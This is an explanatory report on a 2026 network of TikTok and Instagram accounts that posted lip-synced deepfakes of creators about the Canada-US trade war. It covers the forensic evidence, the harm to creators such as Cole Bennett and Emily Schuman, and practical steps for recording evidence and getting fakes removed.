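# Deepfakes of Jasmin Laine, Ron Butler and other creators in the Canada–US trade war: the harm and what Canadian creators can do

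## The network and how it made its fakes

A deepfake is video or audio made or altered with artificial intelligence so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not. Starting in August 2026, a group of TikTok and Instagram accounts posted thousands of deepfakes about the trade war between Canada and the United States. The deepfakes showed social media creators (also called influencers), some of them Canadian. The accounts took videos the creators had filmed of themselves talking about something else and changed the words.

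*Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) showed that the accounts belonged to one network. Ben Steel and seven colleagues at McGill University's Media Ecosystem Observatory, which studies how information spreads in Canada, published the incident report on 12 November. Its main findings describe the victims only as real influencers, "some Canadian", and do not give the number of people the network copied.

Those findings don't mention Jasmin Laine or Ron Butler either. The Canadian victim in *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers' faces to spread political disinformation* (Serapio, 2026), a CTV News story about the McGill research, is Cole Bennett, a 29-year-old political commentator with hundreds of thousands of followers. A Ron Butler hosts *Angry Mortgage*, a podcast about mortgages, interest rates, banks and lenders. Some of the network's videos are about Canadian real estate, so a mortgage commentator's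 face would suit them, but it is unconfirmed that he is the Butler in question. Laine's work, the size of either creator's audience, and which videos may have used their faces are also unconfirmed. The evidence on how the network worked comes from other people's footage, chiefly that of the creators Ashley Hetherington and Andrei Jikh.

### Size and audience

Steel and the co-authors found the network by following repetition. The same video format, titles, captions and typing errors kept turning up on accounts that had no visible connection with one another. The typing errors are the most telling part. Any two people might post about tariffs in a similar style, but they are unlikely to misspell the same word in the same caption. (A copycat who lifted captions whole would reproduce the errors as well, so this evidence ties the videos to a common source more firmly than it ties the accounts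 to a single owner.)

The search found at least 293 accounts, 257 on TikTok and 36 on Instagram. Between 7 August and 4 November 2026, they posted 3,201 videos, which drew 22.1 million plays. The researchers consider these figures undercounts because the network was still growing when they stopped collecting data. The day after publication, TikTok announced that it had taken down accounts, according to CTV News' *TikTok says it has taken down deepfake videos spreading trade falsehoods* (2026).

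One person can play a video several times, and an automatic play that someone scrolls past may also count, so the number of plays doesn't show how many people watched. The videos averaged about 6,900 plays each, but a single story accounted for 5.1 million, nearly a quarter of the total. That story was about a made-up "48-hour ultimatum" from Donald Trump. The other heavily watched videos that the researchers checked also contained clear falsehoods, but a check of the most popular videos can't establish how common falsehoods were across all 3,201.

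TikTok had many more accounts than Instagram and 82% of the plays. But the 36 Instagram accounts averaged more plays each, about 110,000 compared with about 70,000 on TikTok.

Of the network's TikTok followers, 16,055 had accounts registered in Canada and 14,467 in the United States. Steel reports that the two countries together made up most of the following, so the network had fewer than about 61,000 TikTok followers in total, or fewer than 240 per account. Its TikTok videos drew some 18 million plays, at least roughly 300 per follower. An average account had posted about eleven videos, so a follower who watched each of them once would contribute eleven plays. Most of the plays therefore probably came from people who didn't follow the accounts.

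So most of the views must have come from people who did not follow the accounts, presumably because the platforms recommended the videos to them, though bought or automated plays could also have inflated the count. Bennett also pointed to recommendations, telling Serapio about videos "going up in their algorithm" while Albertans were reading up before their referendum. This matters for the creators being impersonated because viewers who see a familiar face in a recommended video have little reason to check which account posted it.

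The main evidence that the network was aiming at Canadians is its subject matter. 84% of its videos were about Canada, and the trade war, which the researchers take to include tariffs, trade talks, boycotts and the economic damage, brought in 71% of all views. The follower figures also suggest targeting. The network had slightly more Canadian followers than American ones, although Canada has only about an eighth of the population of the United States. Without targeting, it should have picked up far more Americans than Canadians. The timing fits as well, since the network was active through a Quebec election, a British Columbia election, Alberta's referendum and the US midterms, and its videos dealt with those votes along with the trade talks.

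### One fake, step by step

On 17 June 2026 Hetherington, who is American, posted a four-minute TikTok about dating as a Christian woman. On 25 October an Instagram account called Raven posted a video in which Hetherington appears to discuss Canadian job losses, US tariffs and the Alberta referendum, though she had said none of it. Her head, hair and eyes are in the same places, frame for frame, as in the TikTok.

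Raven's operator kept only the first 21 seconds of the TikTok and replaced her voice with an AI voice reading a script. The network's scripts were often written by AI too. The researchers call these "AI voices", which leaves open whether the operators tried to imitate each creator's voice or used a stock one.

AI software then redrew Hetherington's lips and lower face to fit the new soundtrack. This is a lip-sync deepfake, in which the footage of the person is real and only the mouth and the area around it are artificial. Such software generally works frame by frame. It locates the face, blanks out the lower part, and uses a neural network to fill the gap with a mouth shaped for the sound at that moment. The network matches the skin tone, lighting and angle of the head to the rest of the frame. It has learned how mouths and sounds go together from many hours of other people talking, so the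 operator needs only a short clip of the victim facing a camera, which creators regularly publish as part of their work.

The method takes little work because it keeps most of the original footage. To invent a convincing person from nothing, software has to get the hair, hands, blinking and room lighting right and keep them consistent from frame to frame. In Raven's video, those details came from Hetherington's own footage, so her likeness, meaning the features by which people recognise her, stayed nearly intact.

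The operator's script ran for 200 seconds, but the clip lasted only 21. Raven's video fills the time by playing the clip forward, then backward, then forward again, for about nine and a half passes. Her head would jump if the clip started over each time, but a reversed pass begins on the exact frame where the forward pass ended. The swaying and blinking of a person sitting and talking look much the same in either direction. Reversed speech would look wrong, but the software has replaced the mouth.

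The loop plays forward and then backward every 42 seconds, so each head movement repeats on that cycle, with a reversed version in between. A viewer who scrolls on after ten seconds won't notice the repetition, but a creator who suspects a fake and watches for a full minute probably will.

### What the pixel comparison shows

Besides inspecting the videos by eye, the researchers lined up Raven's video with Hetherington's original and measured how closely the pixels matched in different parts of the picture, using a correlation where 1 means identical. Over the 21 seconds, the median correlation was 0.90 for the hair, 0.84 for the eyes and 0.61 for the mouth.

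The standard correlation coefficient for two sets of pixels is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where $x_i$ is the brightness of a given pixel in the original, $y_i$ is the brightness of the same pixel in the copy, and the barred letters are the averages. In effect it asks whether the light and dark spots fall in the same places. Take a strip of four pixels with brightness 10, 20, 30 and 40. If the copy reads 15, 25, 35 and 45, then $r$ is still exactly 1, because the copy is a little brighter all over but has the same pattern. If the copy reads 10, 20, 40 and 30, with the last two swapped, $r$ falls to 0.8. That tolerance for overall brightness is useful with social media video, which platforms compress and resize on upload.

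Compression is also the likely reason the hair scores 0.90 and not 1, since a re-uploaded copy can differ that much from the original without anyone editing the hair. The eyes are small and finely detailed, so a slight blur or misalignment lowers their score more, and 0.84 is not surprising. The mouth went through the same compression in the same frames but scored 0.61. The hair serves as a control because it shows roughly how much damage copying alone did, and that damage does not explain the mouth's lower score.

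The figure is not lower still, even though the mouth is artificial, because the software drew the mouth in the right place, in matching colours and under the same light. Only the shape of the lips and chin from moment to moment has changed.

A lip-sync deepfake should match its source footage closely at the top of the head and poorly at the mouth, a pattern that is hard to produce any other way. If the operator had only dubbed a new voice over untouched video, the mouth should have matched about as well as the hair. If Raven had put another person's face onto Hetherington's body, the eyes should have matched poorly too. If AI had generated the whole scene from a photograph, or if Hetherington had recorded a second video in the same chair, the hair would not have followed the June footage frame for frame.

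These numbers come from one pair of videos, and they could be calculated only because somebody found the original. They show that the mouth is different, but not that AI made it so. A patient animator could in principle produce the same scores, though that is unlikely with 3,201 videos in three months.

In the second case, one can detect the fakes by comparing them with one another, without seeing the original. Between 23 and 30 October, an Instagram account with the handle @anasxpongofurrov43 posted six videos of Jikh, all made from the same clip but with different scripts. The head, eyes and shoulders move identically in all six, while the mouth moves differently in each. Nobody gives six different speeches with exactly the same head movements, so at least five of the videos must be fake.

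The scripts also contradict each other. In one, Jikh appears to warn that Canada's economy is collapsing, while in another he appears to say that Canada is building a future beyond the United States. A third opens with a real estate market correction.

The Jikh videos also show how the network could post so much. Once an operator has a usable clip, each further video needs only a new script, a new voice track and another run of the software. The network could therefore have made its 3,201 videos from far fewer stolen clips, and the number of creators copied could be a small fraction of the number of videos. A creator whose clip is stolen may appear in a string of fakes, and may argue the opposite position from one to the next.

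### Who ran it, and why

Steel and the co-authors judge that the network's operators are "almost certainly" outside North America. The main evidence is that the accounts' posting and registration times do not fit a North American day, and that activity drops when it is night in East and Southeast Asia.

For most of the period, Beijing was twelve hours ahead of Toronto, so a lull from 1 to 7 a.m. in Beijing, for example, would fall from 1 to 7 p.m. in Toronto. Someone in Ontario posting by hand would be unlikely to stop during those hours.

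Scheduling software could produce any pattern, but an operator scheduling posts for a Canadian audience would have little reason to stop in the Canadian afternoon. The pattern looks more like people going to bed. It could also be meant to mislead investigators, though registration times would be an odd choice for that.

The case for any particular country is much thinner. Some accounts had Chinese-language settings or a registration in China, and Instagram gives China as Raven's location. The researchers call this the only lead they have on a country. It covers some of the accounts, not all. People can change a language setting in seconds, route their traffic through another country, or buy accounts that a stranger opened. The nightly lull does not narrow things down either, because China shares those hours with Vietnam, the Philippines, Indonesia and several other countries. And even a firm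 location would not reveal whether the operators were working for a government, for a client or for themselves. (Serapio gives the possible region as "east or south Asia". The McGill finding is East and Southeast Asia, which leaves out India and Pakistan.)

The network's purpose is unknown. Its TikTok and Instagram accounts had no visible way to make money, which is usually the first motive people suspect, and the TikTok accounts averaged a few hundred followers at most. By contrast, the 340 Facebook pages that the Observatory reported on in June 2026, which earned money from AI-generated fake news, had a median of 11,000 followers. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), which publishes the Observatory's work, traced that income to Google's advertising systems and other automated ad exchanges, through which companies and public bodies, some of them Canadian, were unknowingly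 paying for the pages. The operators of the TikTok and Instagram network may have meant to build up the accounts and make money from them later, but that is a guess.

The other obvious motive is politics. The Observatory had already found 20 YouTube channels pushing secession to Albertans in April 2026, and the new network's subjects were all political. Yet the Jikh scripts don't fit well with a campaign for any one position. They would make sense if the operators wanted to stir up quarrels whichever side won, or if they had no view on Canada and were testing which scripts people watched. Mohit Rajhans, a media and technology commentator whom Serapio interviewed, pointed out that people can now make this material out of boredom, with no agenda. Boredom seems a poor explanation for 293 accounts, but because the videos cost so little to make, their number is weak evidence of motive.

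Steel and the co-authors describe the operators as people "willing to steal faces" and to spread falsehoods that set Canadians against the United States, their own government and each other. They judge only the operators' conduct, and the videos support that judgment whatever the motive turns out to be.

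## What Laine, Butler and other creators say it did to them

Searches found no account by Jasmin Laine or Ron Butler of how the deepfakes affected them, so the testimony here comes from Cole Bennett and from two creators whose faces appeared in fake advertisements.

Laine is very probably the Canadian political commentator of that name, and her public work shows what a fake could put at risk. On her podcast, *The Jasmin Laine Show*, she describes herself as an award-winning former broadcaster with tens of millions of views across platforms including TikTok and Instagram. An episode from about May 2026 is titled "Media Agrees: 'Poilievre Was Right'", referring to the Conservative politician Pierre Poilievre. Its reading list starts with two opinion pieces critical of Prime Minister Mark Carney, followed by news stories about trade deals and tensions with the United States.

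Laine was already talking about the network's main subject before the network existed, so her followers would find nothing odd in the topic if a deepfake of her attacked the government over tariffs. More of them would notice something odd if it praised the government, but those who believed it might think she had changed sides.

Laine's income depends on what people think of her. In *Over Opinionated With Jasmin Laine*, an earlier version of the podcast, she called herself a full-time content creator, public speaker and brand partner. The current show asks its audience for donations. Even a company that doesn't believe a suspicious clip could be put off by it and choose another brand partner. There is no evidence that Laine has lost a sponsor, a speaking date or a donor.

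One early episode dealt with allegations that Russia had paid right-wing influencers to spread disinformation. Political commentators also risk being suspected of taking foreign money if viewers learn that a video of them came from abroad but not that it was fake.

Even less is known about Butler's position. If he is the host of *Angry Mortgage*, people listen to him before they borrow, so a fake forecast about house prices could cost a listener money and make that listener stop following Butler.

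### Cole Bennett and the referendum

Bennett learned of the videos from some of his followers, who began sending them to him in October 2026 while he was posting about Alberta's referendum. They showed his face with an AI voice laid over it. "The words coming out of my mouth weren't my words," he told Serapio. Serapio describes these as the latest incidents, which implies there had been earlier ones.

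Bennett complains that someone falsely attributed opinions to him. This happened during the referendum, when people were looking for opinions, and in the same weeks that he was publishing his own. An Albertan could have seen the real Bennett and the fake one discussing the referendum on the same evening, with only the account name to tell them apart.

It isn't known what the fakes had him say, how far that was from his real views, or whether he lost followers or work. The method and the month fit the network, but no evidence ties his fakes to particular accounts among the 293.

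A deepfake operator who wants Canadians to stop scrolling has good reason to use a political influencer's face instead of a politician's. In 2025 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy found that influencers wrote about 51% of the posts from the Canadian political accounts it tracked, which also included news media, politicians and parties, but drew 62% of the engagement. An average influencer post therefore got about 1.6 times as much engagement as an average post from the other accounts.

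The Centre also found that these influencers fall into six communities with different leanings. A deepfake that gives a commentator an opinion they don't hold could hurt them if their audience comes mostly from one community. That audience may feel betrayed, and people on the other side who like the video won't necessarily become loyal to the commentator.

### Two creators in fake advertisements

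Emily Schuman writes the lifestyle blog *Cupcakes and Cashmere* and has more than 500,000 Instagram followers. In September 2026, a selfie she had taken in her car years earlier appeared as an advertisement for Gala, a telehealth company she had never heard of. In the ad, she seemed to be holding a vial of weight-loss medication. SmarterArticles' *Deepfakes Did Not Steal Your Face* (2026) recounts her case from an article by Arielle Pardes in the Guardian.

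There were at least two more fakes of Schuman. One showed a darker-haired Schuman putting on foundation for a cosmetics brand called Meroda. Another used AI-generated images of her to promote a blood-testing company called Superpower on TikTok. Schuman called the experience "so violating" and described the copies as "just like me, but the upside-down version".

Her followers saw the weight-loss advertisement before she did and filled her inbox with questions because it seemed unlike her. She and her manager reported it to Meta, Instagram's owner, which took it down after weeks of badgering. But the cosmetics advertisement was still running when Pardes wrote.

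Michel Janse had a similar experience more than two years earlier. She was on her honeymoon when people wrote to tell her about an advertisement for erectile-dysfunction pills. "It was me, in my clothes, in my bedroom," she told Marketing Brew (2024), although she had never made an advertisement there. In the fake, she talked about a husband called "Michael" who had the condition. Its pictures came from a 33-minute YouTube video about her divorce.

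The source of the footage helps to explain why Janse also called it "violating". Somebody took a recording in which she talked about the end of a marriage, kept the room and her clothes, and used it to sell pills. The network similarly turned Ashley Hetherington's video about dating into a talk on tariffs. Creators often film their most personal videos alone at home, which makes those videos easy to redub. This harm doesn't depend on whether anyone believes the fake, since Schuman felt violated even though her followers doubted hers.

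The fake advertisements suggest that the creator took money for an endorsement, which followers may forgive or already half expect. The fake political videos attribute beliefs to the creator, which is closer to faking the product itself for someone like Bennett, whose audience comes for their beliefs.

### Why a false opinion fits a commentator

Schuman's followers spotted the fake because its subject was unusual for her. Bennett's followers also spotted the fake of him, but its subject can't have helped them much, since he was already posting about the referendum.

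Bayes' rule shows how large that difference can be. A follower who sees a video of a familiar creator starts with some odds that it is real, and the topic then shifts those odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid \text{topic})}{P(\text{fake}\mid \text{topic})}=\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{fake})}\times\frac{P(\text{topic}\mid \text{real})}{P(\text{topic}\mid \text{fake})}$$

Suppose the follower starts with odds of 99 to 1 that a video is real, and that 80% of fakes are about Canadian politics. (Both numbers are invented, though the second is near the 84% of the network's videos that were about Canada.) If half of a commentator's genuine videos are about Canadian politics, the odds for a video on that topic become 99 × 0.5 / 0.8, or about 62 to 1, so the follower has little more reason for suspicion than before. If only one in a thousand of a lifestyle creator's genuine videos is about Canadian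 politics, the odds become 99 × 0.001 / 0.8, or about 0.12 to 1. The follower can then conclude from the topic alone, without examining the mouth, that the video is probably fake.

A commentator does have the advantage that regular followers know what he thinks and may notice a reversal, even on an ordinary topic. The network's contradictory scripts for Andrei Jikh would probably have given away at least some of the fakes to anyone who followed him closely. The most dangerous fake for a commentator is therefore one that stays near his real position but goes a step further, for instance by adding an invented fact or a harsher conclusion. His followers would have little reason to question it, and his critics would be eager to share it.

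The mismatch between a deepfake and a lifestyle creator's usual topics protects her only among people who already know her. Someone who has never heard of Hetherington doesn't know that she usually talks about dating and faith, so a video of her discussing Canadian job losses looks like any other video of a woman discussing job losses.

### Trust, income, time and harassment

Bennett, Schuman and Janse all learned of the fakes from people who followed them or wrote to them, and none of them describes a warning from a platform. Those messages don't reveal how many followers were fooled, because people who believe a fake don't write in to ask about it, and some may have left without saying why.

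They also don't prove a loss of trust, since the people who questioned Schuman were giving her a chance to explain, which is roughly what a creator would hope for. They directly show a smaller harm, that she had to answer for something she hadn't done.

The evidence on income is weak. *AI Is Put On Blast for Stealing Creators' Faces, Businesses Could Suffer* (Michelle, 2026) reports concern that impersonation by scammers will reduce creators' income and damage their reputations. The concern is reasonable, but Bennett, Schuman and Janse give no figure for any losses. Lost deals would be hard to detect because companies that decide against approaching a creator rarely tell them.

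The best-documented harm is lost time. Even with her manager's help, Schuman took weeks to get one advertisement removed. Dealing with the network would have been much harder. When it started in August, Steel and the co-authors found three active accounts posting a total of two videos a day. By early November, 157 active accounts were posting 108 a day. One creator's face would appear in only some of those videos, but anyone looking for it would have had to check about fifty times as many new videos a day as in August, spread over accounts with unrelated names.

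There is no testimony of harassment or threats, though both are easy to imagine for someone who seems to take sides in a referendum.

### Does a fake lower people's opinion of the person?

The network's 22.1 million plays don't measure reputational damage. A play harms someone's reputation only if the viewer knows who the person is, or comes across them later and remembers the video. The viewer also has to believe the video and think less of the person because of it.

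The first condition probably rules out a large share of the plays. The name Raven didn't identify Hetherington, and many of the Canadians who saw the video wouldn't have known who she was. They may have come away with false beliefs about Canada, but they had no opinion of Hetherington to change.

A single account made six fakes of Jikh. At the network's average of about 6,900 plays per video, six fakes of a creator would draw about 41,000 plays. If one play in a hundred came from someone who recognised the face, about 400 plays could affect the creator's reputation. If one in five did, more than 8,000 could. Both shares are guesses. The share is likely to be near the low end for an American lifestyle creator whose fakes appear in Canadian feeds. It could be much nearer the high end for a commentator on Alberta politics whose fakes appear in Alberta during a referendum, or for Laine if the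 fakes reached Canadians who follow politics.

An experiment could measure the rest by randomly assigning viewers to watch a genuine clip of the creator, the fake, or the fake followed by a correction, then asking everyone to rate their trust in the creator. Suppose the average ratings are 7.0 out of 10 for the genuine clip, 6.5 for the fake and 6.8 for the fake with a correction, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2. The fake would have lowered trust by 0.5 points, or a quarter of a standard deviation, and the correction would have restored 0.3 points, leaving two-fifths of the damage. Detecting the 0.5-point drop with the usual 80% reliability would take about 250 people per group.

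Nobody is known to have run such a test for Laine, Butler, Bennett or the other creators the network copied. Experiments on deepfakes often use politicians, and their results may not apply to creators. Most viewers already like or dislike a well-known politician, so one more video would have to change a settled opinion. When viewers barely know a creator, they may base their opinion mostly on the fake.

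A creator's own statistics are a poor substitute. Bennett could compare his follower count before and after October, but political commentators gain and lose followers during a referendum whether or not anyone is faking them. His count could rise even if the fakes kept some people from following him. Comparing his numbers over the same weeks with those of similar Alberta commentators whom nobody had faked would be more informative, but one creator's figures vary so much that a modest loss could still go unnoticed.

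A correction will probably undo only part of the harm. Psychologists have long known of a "continued influence effect", in which people who have accepted a correction still draw on the false information in later judgments. A viewer may know that Bennett never said the words and still feel a little cooler towards him, without remembering why.

Corrections also tend to reach the wrong people. Bennett can post one on his own account, but many of the people who were recommended the fakes don't follow him. Of the followers who will see it, some told him about the fakes and others might never have seen one. Telling them may still be worthwhile because it prepares them for the next fake, but it does little for the strangers who watched the video.

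A label on the video itself would reach everyone who watched it. Steel and co-authors found that TikTok had marked only 4% of the videos built on real creators' footage as AI-generated, and that the network disclosed its use of AI on none of them. Labelling so few may even have made the rest more believable, because viewers who have seen TikTok mark some videos as AI-generated may assume unmarked ones are real.

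Fakes can also lead people to distrust a creator's genuine videos. Bennett's followers have a reason to doubt his once they know that fakes of him are going around, and an opponent who dislikes something he really said can suggest that it was AI, leaving him to prove that he said it.

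## Recording the evidence and getting the videos removed

A creator who finds a deepfake of themselves should save the evidence before reporting the post, because the platform will delete it if the report succeeds. CaraComp's *Deepfake* (2026), a guide from a company that sells face-recognition software, likewise recommends taking screenshots that include the web address before reporting the post and asking the platform to remove it. It also advises against forwarding the fake to ask friends whether it is real, since every share makes another copy. Followers who spot a fake, as Cole Bennett's did, can help by sending the link instead of reposting the video.

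### What to save

The record for each fake starts with the full web addresses of the video and the account. A display name isn't enough, because the owner can change it and other accounts can use the same one. The Instagram account called Raven, for example, has the handle jellyfish.3589427. The record should also include a screenshot of Instagram's label giving the account's country, since the label disappears with the account.

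The creator should then write down the date, the time (with the time zone) and the number of views. Checking the views again an hour later shows whether the video is still spreading. A video that has gone from 40,000 to 46,000 views in that hour is more urgent than one that has stayed at 200,000 for a week.

A creator benefits from keeping two copies of the video, a downloaded file and a screen recording of the page as it plays. The download has a better picture and may contain hidden data about the software that made the video, while the recording shows which account posted it. The creator can also calculate a hash of the file, a short string of characters worked out from its contents. Changing even one byte produces a different hash, so a creator who emails the hash to a lawyer that day can show later that nobody has edited the file since. The hash doesn't prove where the file came from,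 so the creator also needs the screen recording and a note of who recorded it and when.

The original clip is the best proof that a lip-sync video is fake, but finding it may be the slowest step. The clothes, hair and background in the fake help narrow the search. DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025) traced a fake of Mark Carney, which went viral the day before the 2025 federal election, to a genuine address he gave on 27 March about US tariffs.

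The creator can then play the two videos side by side, as Steel and the co-authors did with Raven's video and Ashley Hetherington's original. The forward-and-backward loop makes them awkward to line up. If the stolen clip lasts $L$ seconds and the fake has been playing for $t$ seconds, let $m$ be the remainder when $t$ is divided by $2L$. The matching moment in the original is then

$$\text{original time}=\begin{cases} m & \text{if } m\le L\\ 2L-m & \text{if } m>L\end{cases}$$

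Raven's clip lasts 21 seconds, so playing it forward and then backward takes 42 seconds. At 92 seconds, where the researchers' comparison begins, the remainder after dividing by 42 is 8, so the picture should match the original at 8 seconds. At 70 seconds the remainder is 28 and the clip is running backward, so the picture should match the original at 42 − 28 = 14 seconds. A moderator may spend very little time on a report, so three or four pairs of still frames showing the same head with different lips will probably help more than a long explanation.

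The creator also has to show that the original came first. The date on the page usually settles that, and TikTok offers a second check, because the long number in a video's address contains the upload time. Dividing the number by $2^{32}$ and dropping the remainder gives the seconds since the start of 1970. For Hetherington's original,

$$\left\lfloor \frac{7652448656527772959}{2^{32}}\right\rfloor = 1{,}781{,}724{,}546$$

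which is 3:29 p.m. in Toronto on 17 June 2026, more than four months before Raven's version. TikTok could change its numbering at any time, so this works best as support for the displayed date.

Creators can also test a video in a minute with TikTok's free public checker, Identify AI-Generated Content (Kitson, 2026, *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*). It accepts video files of up to 100 MB and looks for invisible watermarks and hidden data that CapCut, Dreamina and other apps from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, put into what they make. A positive result would be strong evidence, but a negative one means very little because the operator may have used another company's software.

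### Choosing the complaint

Impersonation fits the network's accounts badly, even though it looks like the obvious category. Raven doesn't claim to be Hetherington, and the account that posted six fakes of Andrei Jikh doesn't use his name. A moderator who checks the profile for a stolen name and photograph won't find either. The report should therefore say that the account looks genuine but its videos show a real person saying things they never said.

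Both companies change their forms often, so the current wording matters more than any description of it. As of 2025, anyone could report an impersonating account in either app. Instagram also had a separate form for the person being impersonated or their representative, and requested a photo of government ID with it. Meta, which owns Instagram, also banned using someone's pictures to deceive people, and that rule fits what the network did better than a rule against copied profiles.

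On TikTok, a complaint about undisclosed AI fits the videos better. CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026) notes that TikTok has for several years required people to label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video. The network never labelled its videos. Anyone can make this complaint, and it shouldn't need ID, but TikTok could respond by labelling the video instead of removing it.

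TikTok's misinformation rule gives a firmer basis for removal. The company quoted it when removing a post in May 2026 (European Commission, *Statement of reason details*, 2026). The rule bans misinformation "that could cause significant harm to individuals or society", including misleading AI-generated content, whatever the poster intended. A report under this rule should point to a false statement in the script as well as the faked mouth movements. It could still fail if the moderator doesn't think the harm is significant. A fake in which Jikh is cheerful about Canada's future would be harder to get removed than one announcing an ultimatum that Donald Trump never gave.

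A complaint to Instagram should start with the deception, the false claim or the invasion of privacy, and mention AI as the method. A complaint that mentions only AI is weaker because Meta announced in 2024 that it would stop removing videos just for being manipulated and would label them instead, unless they broke another rule.

Privacy complaints generally have to come from the person in the video or someone acting for them. For Instagram, Meta has judged these complaints by whether privacy law in that person's country requires removal, so a Canadian can argue for removal but can't be certain of getting it. TikTok's 2025 guidelines barred realistic AI content showing a private adult without permission, but gave public figures narrower protection, chiefly against fake endorsements. A political commentator with a large following could be treated as either. A creator can avoid that question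 by describing the video as a false political endorsement, if the script supports it.

The platform normally sends its decision on a report through the app, and the creator can usually appeal a refusal. The creator should save the report number, the decision and the dates of both the report and the decision, because they show when the platform learned of the video. The creator can also file a separate copyright complaint about the stolen footage at the same time.

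### Why reporting one video at a time fails

Between August and early November the network went from 2 videos a day to 108, but each active account kept posting about 0.7 videos a day. The operators expanded the network by adding accounts, so removing a single video doesn't slow them down. Removing an account at least takes down its older videos too, about eleven on average, and forces the operators to replace it.

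If growth had been steady, daily output would have doubled about every 15 days. A creator who could just keep up with the new videos for two weeks would have had about twice as many to check in the next two.

TikTok's automatic labelling caught only 4% of the videos built on real creators' footage, so it gave those creators almost no help. The rate is probably so low because some labels depend on the uploader's honesty and others on watermarks or hidden data that many programs don't add. Detectors that analyse the picture itself have trouble with lip-sync deepfakes because nearly everything in the frame is real.

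TikTok knew about this kind of account before the network appeared. On 14 July, *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company would test ways to detect accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, money and medicine. The network posted its first videos 24 days later. It is unconfirmed whether the test had started by then or covered Canada.

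Suppose a creator files $R$ reports a day, a share $s$ of them succeed, each removal takes $d$ days, and the plays a video has still to come halve every $h$ days. With $V$ as the average number of plays per video, about 6,900, the plays prevented by a day's reports are

$$R\times s\times V\times 2^{-d/h}$$

Take ten reports a day, half of them successful, with removal after three days and a half-life of one day. The creator prevents 10 × 0.5 × 6,900 × 1/8, or about 4,300 plays, while the network's 108 new videos collect some 745,000. If all ten reports worked instantly, the figure would rise to 69,000, still only 9% of the total. (The success rate, delay and half-life are invented, since neither platform is known to have published them for this network.)

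A creator only needs to stop the fakes of themselves, not the whole network. If they appeared in five of the 108 videos, ten reports a day would be enough. But they would have to find those five first, and in this example seven-eighths of the plays would have happened before the removal. Getting a video removed after weeks, as Emily Schuman did with her weight-loss advertisement, would prevent almost no plays. Late removal does more good with an advertisement, which can keep running as long as somebody pays for it.

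The average also hides how unevenly plays were spread across the videos. The made-up Trump ultimatum alone drew about 740 times the average number of plays. If 1,000 videos averaged 6,900 plays and ten of them had 500,000 each, the other 990 would average only about 1,900, and the ten would account for 72% of all plays. A creator who reported ten of the 1,000 at random would most likely miss every popular one.

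A creator with limited time should use the second view count to identify the fakes whose views are rising fastest and report those first, even if an older one has a larger total. Searching for the exact caption, including any misspellings, may turn up the same video on other accounts.

### What the platforms removed in November

All the accounts Steel and co-authors had identified were still active on 11 November 2026, 96 days after the network's first videos. Their report came out the next day. CTV News published the Canadian Press story *A deepfake video network is spreading false information about the U.S. trade* (2026) at 2:28 p.m. Eastern time that day. At 11:33 the following morning, CTV News published TikTok's statement that it had removed accounts associated with the network.

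The two stories appeared 21 hours apart, which suggests that TikTok could act quickly once it had a documented set of accounts and press attention, though it may already have been investigating. If the network kept up its early November pace, it added about 900 videos between the end of the researchers' data and the statement.

No one has confirmed how many of the 257 TikTok accounts the company removed, or whether copies came back under new names. The operators still had their source clips and scripts, so they could post the videos again. They had built the network in only about three months, so a count in December or January would be a fairer test of the removal than one taken the next day.

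Meta's response to the 36 Instagram accounts is also unconfirmed, but Instagram has acted on related complaints. In *TikTok And Instagram Nix AI-Influencers That Cosplay Black Women*, Hill (2026) reported in June that TikTok and Instagram were taking steps to remove AI-generated influencers who appeared to use Black women's content without consent.

Meta's policy against "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" also lets it remove many accounts as one operation. According to testimony on openparliament.ca, Meta did this with Spamouflage, a long-running campaign that it linked to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. It connected separate clusters of activity and removed thousands of accounts and pages. A creator can't do that investigation alone, but a list of accounts with the same clip, captions and typos would give Meta evidence to start from.

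### Meta's record in the 2025 election

The Observatory had already measured how well Meta removed political fakes during the 2025 federal election. *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites* (Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues, 2025) identified 83 Facebook pages running fraudulent advertisements, some with deepfakes of politicians. About half of the pages were still up when the paper was written.

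The share of pages Meta had removed varied with the time of day, from 41% on the morning of 24 April to 55% by the end of that day. New pages started advertising in the morning, and Meta took many of them down after people reported them, but a page may serve its purpose within one working day.

Removed videos also returned with small changes. Lavigne and colleagues saw the same fake CBC broadcast, with a deepfake of Carney promoting an investment platform, on 10, 11, 13 and 16 April. The advertisers had zoomed in slightly or added bands around the picture. The researchers note that a platform can block exact copies by comparing hashes, but that changing a single pixel defeats the comparison.

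That is true of the ordinary hash a creator would use to protect evidence. A perceptual hash, by contrast, changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly. Facebook published one, called PDQ, in 2019. Zooming in or adding a border can still defeat such systems because it moves everything in the frame. The returning videos therefore show that Meta's method wasn't enough, but not which method it was using.

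The researchers also tested whether a computer could pick out the advertisements. In under an hour, they wrote a script that used LLaVA 7B, an AI model small enough to run on a laptop, to classify 90 screenshots. The script ran the model three times on each screenshot and took the majority answer. It correctly identified whether a screenshot contained political content 94% of the time, missing three political advertisements, and whether it showed a politician's likeness 90% of the time, missing seven.

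If those percentages cover all 90 screenshots, the model made about five mistakes on political content, two of them false alarms. That is a good result for an hour's work with a small model, and it supports the researchers' complaint that Meta relied on advertisers to declare their own advertisements political. But genuine campaign advertisements are political too, so the test doesn't show that the model could tell a real commentator from a redubbed one.

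### TikTok's likeness detection

On 20 November 2026, a week after its statement about the network, TikTok announced the global launch of a likeness detection tool. The tool looks for a registered person's face in other people's uploads and alerts that person when it finds a match. This would spare creators most of the searching, which is the hardest part of reporting.

Reports differ on who can use TikTok's deepfake detection tool. CP24 lists politicians and accounts with many followers, while Kitson mentions politicians and government officials. Euronews' *TikTok rolls out deepfake detection tool for public figures* (2026) also describes it as a feature for politicians. The required number of followers is unconfirmed, and TikTok is introducing the tool gradually, so some people who qualify may not have it yet.

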